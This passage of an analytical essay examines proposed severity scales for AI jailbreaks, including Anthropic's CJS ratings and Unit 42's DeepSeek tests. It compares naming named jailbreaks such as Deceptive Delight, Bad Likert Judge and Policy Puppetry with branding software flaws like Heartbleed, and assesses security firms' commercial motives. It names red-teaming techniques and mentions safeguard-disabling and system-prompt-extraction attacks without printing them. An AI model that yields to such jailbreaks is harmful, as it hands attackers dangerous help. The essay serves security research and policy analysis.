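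Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before then would have given attackers something very valuable, but the same behaviour now rates CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability, so finding it gives attackers nothing. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one example Anthropic rated CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks.

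If Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, Amazon's finding would also have a capability gain of zero and be rated CJS-0, the lowest rating on the scale, even though it has had the largest consequences of any jailbreak so far. That rating may be right, but Anthropic helped write the scale after arguing publicly that the finding was minor, so the scale's rules are not independent support for that argument.

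Raters also face a difficulty when they measure how much a jailbreak adds to other available tools. If several developers' models can be jailbroken to do the same dangerous task, each new jailbreak could score low even though together they make the task easy. The score depends on whether raters count only what rival models do with their safeguards working, or also what they do once jailbroken.

A working jailbreak technique gets the top discoverability score once a security firm publishes it. The same technique could have scored 0 if the firm had reported it in confidence. Publication therefore raises the severity rating if the capability gain is above zero.

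### Rating the DeepSeek demonstrations

Unit 42's tests of a DeepSeek model in January 2025 make a useful worked example, because the firm itself described the kind of material it obtained as readily available online. Only the demonstrations related to hacking fall within the scale. The scores below are estimates:

| Axis | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Material readily available online | 0, so the rating ends at CJS-0 |
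| Breadth | More than one kind of hacking-related output | Above 0, if anyone scored it |
| Ease of weaponisation | Only a few messages, but some follow-up by the researchers | Moderate, if anyone scored it |
| Discoverability | All three techniques already public | Full score, if anyone scored it |

The rating depends entirely on the first row. A high attack success rate would not change the rating, because a technique that always produces freely available material still provides no capability gain. A high success rate could affect only the score for ease of weaponisation, since a more reliable technique needs fewer attempts.

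Much of Unit 42's other work falls outside the scale, including its tests on hate speech, harassment and self-harm. Anthropic also excludes techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, noting that it publishes those prompts itself. Such leaks were one of the eight categories in Unit 42's test of Bad Likert Judge. A CJS-0 rating for the DeepSeek demonstrations therefore doesn't mean the techniques were harmless in every other respect.

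### Whether novices gain anything

One reply to the zero rating is that information available online can still be hard for a beginner to find, understand and put together. A model that assembles it into a working script may help that beginner even if an expert would learn nothing from it.

Anthropic's draft leaves some room for this. The capability axis compares the output with what attackers can already obtain and gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices, which suggests a low score but not necessarily zero. Mitchell's account is more favourable to the reply, because in his summary a jailbreak can also count as severe if it "materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed" for a harmful task.

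The difference between 0 and 1 for capability gain matters a great deal because a 0 ends the scoring. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and that a rater gives the DeepSeek demonstrations 2 for breadth, 2 for ease and 4 for discoverability. A capability gain of 1 makes the total 9 out of 16, but if the gain is 0, the other 8 points aren't counted. Two raters who disagree slightly about the capability gain for novices could therefore reach very different ratings.

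Some evidence suggests that people with harmful aims find jailbreaks useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports don't show that the attackers gained more than they could have from a search engine or from harmless-looking questions to the same model.

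The DeepSeek demonstrations offer little support, because the researchers had to follow up a vague first answer before they obtained malware code. Unlike security researchers, novices may not know what to ask next or recognise code that will not work. Anthropic lowers the capability score when a user needs expert judgement to pick out the good answers. A proper test of the reply would give novices the same task with a jailbroken model and with ordinary search, then compare how many succeed. Until someone runs that test, a score of 1 is defensible for these demonstrations, but a high score is not.

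### Criticism and a second proposal

The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the idea but warns against repeating the mistakes security teams made with CVSS. For years organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system mattered. One study found that choosing flaws by severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. The US government has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for its agencies with a method that gives more weight to these factors.

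A jailbreak rating has the same gap, because none of the four axes measures what the model can access. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is a serious danger in an AI agent that controls a company's systems. A different set of axes, which CNAS had proposed in June, comes somewhat closer because one of them, "depth", separates jailbreaks that work for a single message from those that last through a conversation or a long task by an agent.

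Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies are writing the scale that will be used to rate their own models. It suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author discloses that they are a founding member of that project.

A jailbreak's rating can depend heavily on the criteria used. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, also rates jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of the score on the share of developers and models affected, and the rest on how flexible the technique is across subjects and how dangerous its output is. HiddenLayer reported that Policy Puppetry worked on all 21 models it listed, from eight companies. If those were all the models HiddenLayer tested, the technique would get 4 points for its reach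 alone, even if everything it produced were available online. In that case, it would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, which measures breadth by the number of attack tasks, not the number of developers.

In the main development since July, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system on 10 November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment among the system's criteria, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. An industry body is more neutral than a single developer, and its involvement makes a common standard more likely. Resilient Cyber's objection still applies, because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the system would cover.

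## Why security firms name jailbreaks

Security firms had been naming software flaws for a decade before they began naming jailbreaks. A name clearly draws attention to a flaw, but there is little good evidence that it speeds up repairs. It also brings publicity to the firm, which often recommends its own products in the post announcing the flaw. This commercial interest is a reason to check the firm's results, but it does not make them wrong.

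### Heartbleed and its imitators

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their connections. Attackers could use it to read a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24% to 55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. The flaw's number in the public catalogue is CVE-2014-0160, but most people know it by the name the security firm Codenomicon chose.

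Google found the Heartbleed flaw first and told the OpenSSL project on 1 April 2014. Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April and told Finland's national cybersecurity centre the next day. On Saturday 5 April, one of the firm's developers coined the name as a play on "Heartbeat", the faulty feature, and a colleague acquired a matching web address, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How and why the ‘Heartbleed’ bug got its name* (2014). The Finnish centre did not contact OpenSSL until Monday 7 April, the day OpenSSL released its fix.

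Codenomicon was therefore preparing its publicity before OpenSSL received its report. This probably did little harm, because Google had already told OpenSSL about the flaw and Codenomicon put its website online only after the fix. But the disclosure was hasty in other ways. Durumeric and colleagues found that Ubuntu, Cisco and other affected vendors learned of the flaw only when it became public, which delayed repairs.

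Codenomicon's chief executive, David Chartier, said the firm wanted the news to reach people outside the security community. He later credited the name and the "cute" logo with getting organisations to act quickly, according to CMO's *Marketing experts highlight brand lessons in Heartbleed security flaw*. A branding expert quoted in the same article said Codenomicon also benefited because people now associated its brand with the success.

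Other discoverers soon copied the practice of naming vulnerabilities, though not always for commercial reasons. Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019) traces the name Shellshock to a Twitter joke that a flaw is not "big until there's a logo". Grooten writes in *It's fine for vulnerabilities to have names* (2016) that the researchers who named POODLE had no interest in marketing.

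Some of the imitations were overblown. In 2015 the security firm CrowdStrike announced "Venom", and Fortune reported that it "shatters cloud security". According to the Christian Science Monitor's *What the security industry can learn from the World Health Organization*, the alarm faded as more experts examined the flaw. A year later, the discoverers of "Badlock" ran a full marketing campaign, which provoked a backlash because the flaw was much less serious than they had implied. The software company Red Hat judged that only two of the many branded flaws from 2020 needed extra explanation for its customers.

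### CERT/CC's neutral names

At the end of October 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) announced a different approach, a program called Vulnonym that posted a neutral name on Twitter for each newly catalogued flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities*, the program converted each catalogue number into a unique pair of numbers and used them to select an adjective and a noun, so that CVE-2020-16006, for example, became "Privileged Ukulele".

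Leigh Metcalf, a CERT/CC researcher, wrote that discoverers often use sensational names to make their work more visible. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot*, she also warned that not every named flaw is severe. Neutral names, however, can fail to convey that a flaw is serious, as "Brisk Squirt" did for a high-risk flaw.

The experiment could not show whether frightening names distort priorities. Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020) quotes Metcalf as saying that it "really only tests whether names are more memorable than numbers". To find out, CERT/CC would have had to assign frightening and neutral names at random to similar flaws and compare how quickly companies responded. Instead, it asked users whether the names were useful.

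### Whether a name speeds up repairs

The Danish security firm Secunia claimed in 2014 that flaws with catchy names get more thorough fixes. CIO's *Catchy nicknames prompt more patching of vulnerabilities* and The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* (2015) together give its figures for three sets of OpenSSL flaws:

| Disclosed in 2014 | Famous name | Products fixed |
|---|---|---|
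| April | Heartbleed | 600 within 40 days |
| June | None comparable | 800 |
| August | None | 75 after 100 days, of about 200 affected |

The August figure supports Secunia's claim, but the June figure does not. A flaw without a comparably famous name led to fixes for more products than Heartbleed did, perhaps because companies were still paying attention to OpenSSL. The totals also depend on how many products each flaw affected, which the coverage gives only for August. If Heartbleed had affected 1,600 products, for example, 600 fixes would be the same share as 75 out of 200.

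Jericho (2015), in *Reviewing the Secunia 2015 Vulnerability Review*, objected that Secunia counted the same flaw again for each company whose products contained it. This matters less for a count of repaired products than for a count of flaws, but it is a reason to treat the firm's statistics with caution.

Durumeric and colleagues more carefully compared Heartbleed with a 2008 flaw that had made encryption keys easy to guess in Debian's version of OpenSSL. Server operators patched Heartbleed somewhat faster than they had dealt with the Debian flaw. The researchers thought publicity had helped but wrote that "the exact causes are difficult to determine".

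The comparison also depends on what counts as a repair. Debian users had to replace their certificates, the files that identify a site and contain its public key, and the researchers counted a Debian server as repaired only once it had a strong key. By the equivalent standard, operators responded more slowly to Heartbleed than to the Debian flaw in 2008. Of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after Heartbleed's disclosure, 73% installed the fix within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that replaced them, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave them no protection. Heartbleed's fame may have helped get the fix installed, but it did not get most operators to replace their certificates.

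Direct contact had a clearer effect. Three weeks after disclosure, the researchers emailed the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, contacting one group before the other to compare them. They found that notification increased patching by 47%. All seventeen operators who answered a follow-up survey had already heard of Heartbleed, but many had missed particular servers or did not control them. The researchers could not tell whether operators would have responded as well to emails about an obscure flaw.

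Two other studies examined publicity in general, without comparing named flaws with unnamed ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* found that disclosure made software companies 137% more likely to release a fix, and that immediate disclosure brought fixes forward by almost 29 days. However, publishing working attack code may do harm. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that organisations took about ten days longer to repair flaws when attack code came out first. This is a correlation, and attack code may be more likely to come out first for flaws that are hard to fix.

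Practitioners disagree about the long-term effect of naming flaws. Cris Thomas of IBM told Axios that his team rarely found Heartbleed any more but constantly found two Windows flaws known by their numbers. His examples are poorly chosen, because the Conficker and WannaCry worms had made both flaws notorious under other names. Red Hat cites a 2017 scan that found more than 200,000 devices still vulnerable to Heartbleed. Security Intelligence, an IBM publication, stated in 2015 that Heartbleed's patch rate differed only slightly from that of a much less famous flaw.

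These results apply only loosely to jailbreaks. Thousands of companies had to repair Heartbleed on their own servers, but only a few developers can retrain a commercial model or change its filters. There seems to be no study of whether developers block named jailbreaks faster than unnamed ones.

Names could also lead developers to work on the wrong problems. The security firm Tenable interviewed security chiefs and analysts for *Stop the Presses*, and most said news coverage of flaws had disrupted their normal work. Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode told Axios that companies without a good system for setting priorities tend to fix branded flaws first, because customers ask about them. AI developers may feel the same pressure to block a jailbreak in the news before a more dangerous one that only its discoverer knows about.

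### Product recommendations

Unit 42's posts vary in how directly they promote its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. The Deceptive Delight post ends with a line directing readers to Unit 42's incident-response team, which helps organisations that have been hacked. The DeepSeek post and the study of 17 products include a similar line, but they also recommend the company's products and its AI Security Assessment, both in the opening summary and at the end. Unit 42 wrote that the assessment could "speed up innovation, boost productivity and enhance your cybersecurity".

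The research only weakly supports that recommendation. Unit 42 tested whether chatbots produce forbidden material, but the measures it recommends help a company monitor how its employees use AI, especially unapproved tools. Such monitoring may be useful, but it would not stop a criminal from jailbreaking DeepSeek at home. Neither post tests any of the products it recommends.

Other firms also follow their findings with a sales message. Microsoft recommended its own products in the Skeleton Key post, and HiddenLayer did the same after describing Policy Puppetry. Van hamme also closes *Jailbreaking*, a sceptical article for the Belgian company Blue41, by inviting organisations to contact the company. He argues that jailbreaks attract media attention although "Companies do not care about jailbreaking". He reasons that attackers can download open models with the safeguards already removed, and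 that jailbreaks mostly yield information available elsewhere. He expects the risks to grow as AI systems gain more autonomy.

The large security companies were building AI security businesses during the same period. In May 2024, five months before Deceptive Delight, Palo Alto Networks announced products for protecting AI systems, and in April 2025 it agreed to buy the specialist firm Protect AI. Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in August 2024. In September 2025, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera and F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI. These firms therefore had more to gain from customers' worries about AI, although the deals are not evidence that named jailbreaks brought in any sales.

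### One percentage and a model in the news

A single success rate is useful for publicity because a journalist can quote it without explaining the test. "More than 60%" fits in a headline much more easily than the detailed results. Bad Likert Judge raised the success rate by about 80 percentage points on four models and about 30 on the other two, and the strongest filters reduced it to roughly 8%.

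The filter result was also less useful for selling Palo Alto Networks' products, because customers could turn on the filters that came with the AI services without buying anything from the company. Unit 42 published the result anyway, and in its study of 17 products it also pointed readers to OpenAI's and Microsoft's filters. A firm interested only in sales would probably have left this out.

A well-timed jailbreak disclosure can attract as much attention as one that reports a success rate. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week it was news around the world. Unit 42's post on jailbreaking a DeepSeek model was online by 31 January. The post calls DeepSeek "a notable new competitor" and gives no success rate, so the model's name was what mainly attracted journalists. NeuralTrust later used the launches of Grok 4 and GPT-5 in a similar way.

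Firms have good reason to publish quickly. TechTarget's *Infosec news cycles* found that searches for major security events stayed high for only a few weeks on average. Speed also helps customers, who in January 2025 had to decide whether to let employees use DeepSeek. But the post did not give them the comparison with alternatives that they needed.

Unit 42 usually withholds names to avoid giving a false impression of particular companies. That reason applies just as well to a post about a single developer, so its choice to name DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the policy. Unit 42 may have named DeepSeek for the news value, or because anyone could download the model and check the result.

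### The case for names

A name gives people a way to refer to a jailbreak. Software flaws already have catalogue numbers, so "Heartbleed" was a second label for a flaw people could look up by number. Most jailbreaks have no such number, so without a name, a developer, a customer and a researcher may struggle to tell whether they are discussing the same technique. The academic study that provides the best independent evidence on Deceptive Delight calls its version "narrative misdirection", so a search for Unit 42's name could easily miss it.

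Names also help testers turn a finding into a repeatable check. Keysight released its Deceptive Delight test on 20 June 2025, eight months after Unit 42's post, and other companies have added Bad Likert Judge to their tools. Customers can then ask whether a product resists a specific attack. Keysight has a commercial interest too, since it sells a subscription to test updates, but a paid test can still find a real weakness.

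However, tests with the same name can differ. Keysight's version of Deceptive Delight and Promptfoo's version of Bad Likert Judge both use a single message, unlike the originals. A product that passes one of these tests might still be vulnerable to the original attack, so a tool's documentation should state which version it uses.

Publicity may also be the only way to get a response from some developers, since several offer no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* advises researchers to give the maker a chance to fix a flaw before publishing. When the maker's past behaviour, such as threatening researchers with lawsuits, makes that impractical, CERT/CC sees a benefit in telling the public anyway. It also notes that media attention can force companies to change their priorities. It answers "Maybe" to the question of whether branded flaws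 are good or bad for security overall.

Publicity can pressure a developer to fix a jailbreak only if the public knows which developer is responsible. Unit 42 did not name the eight models it tested with Deceptive Delight, so its disclosure put no pressure on any particular developer to fix the problem.

But Unit 42 also lost publicity by withholding the models' names, though this may have spared it arguments with large developers. "OpenAI model jailbroken" would have been a much stronger headline than one about "Model 3", as Dark Reading's headline about Bad Likert Judge showed.

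### Evidence of motive

Codenomicon's chief executive explained why his firm wanted a memorable name, but the evidence of motive for the jailbreak disclosures is mostly indirect. The product recommendations show that Palo Alto Networks wanted its research posts to promote its business, but not why the researchers chose a technique, a name or a threshold for success. Much of the promotional wording is identical in the DeepSeek and 17-product posts, which suggests that it is standard company text rather than a conclusion the researchers drew from each study.

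Unit 42's mistakes in the Bad Likert Judge post look more like careless checking than deliberate exaggeration to increase sales. The overstated average increase was in the results section, while the summary, which more people read, gave the lower and roughly correct figure. The impossible figure for content filters made the filters look better, not the attack.

Academics and independent researchers also benefit from attention. Red Hat says that discoverers compete for money, fame and academic careers, and that many have adopted branding to get noticed. Academic and corporate researchers also named Crescendo and the Context Fusion Attack, so a memorable name is weak evidence that a disclosure is mainly marketing.

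### Telling research from marketing

How a firm handles its evidence is a better guide than its choice of name. Outsiders can ask whether it released its data, compared the technique with earlier attacks, told the developers and corrected its errors. The five best-known disclosures did as follows on the first three:

| Disclosure | Data released | Compared with earlier attacks | Developers told |
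|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key | No success rates | No | Yes, according to Microsoft |
| Deceptive Delight | Averages only | No | Not mentioned |
| Bad Likert Judge | Averages only | Only in a later study | Not mentioned |
| Policy Puppetry | A template, but no success rates | No | Not mentioned |
| Echo Chamber | Code and data with the later paper | In the later paper | Yes, according to NeuralTrust |

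Security firms can release data without releasing a working attack. Unit 42 could have published the topic, version, anonymous model number and scores for each of its 8,000 Deceptive Delight cases, without any prompts or answers. Outsiders could then have calculated a proper margin of error and seen whether a few topics produced most of the successes. They would still have needed the answers to check the judge's decisions, but Unit 42 could have shared those privately with other researchers.

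Whether a firm compares its new technique with an existing attack is a useful sign of its priorities, because the comparison takes little extra work once the firm has built a test but can show that the new technique is no better. Telling the developers also matters, because the Heartbleed experiment suggests that direct notice can prompt repairs even when a problem is already widely known, but it doesn't show whether the firm's results are accurate.

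Unit 42 has a poor record of correcting errors. It repeated the impossible filter figure in its study of 17 products. It updated the DeepSeek post twice on 31 January 2025, once "to make clarifications to the text". It did not say what it had changed, so readers who had quoted the post could not tell whether they needed to correct anything.

Durumeric and colleagues handled their own error much better. Their scanner sometimes recorded a vulnerable server as safe when the connection timed out. They explained the cause, estimated that the scanner had missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of cases, and described how this affected their results. They also published their data and the scanner.
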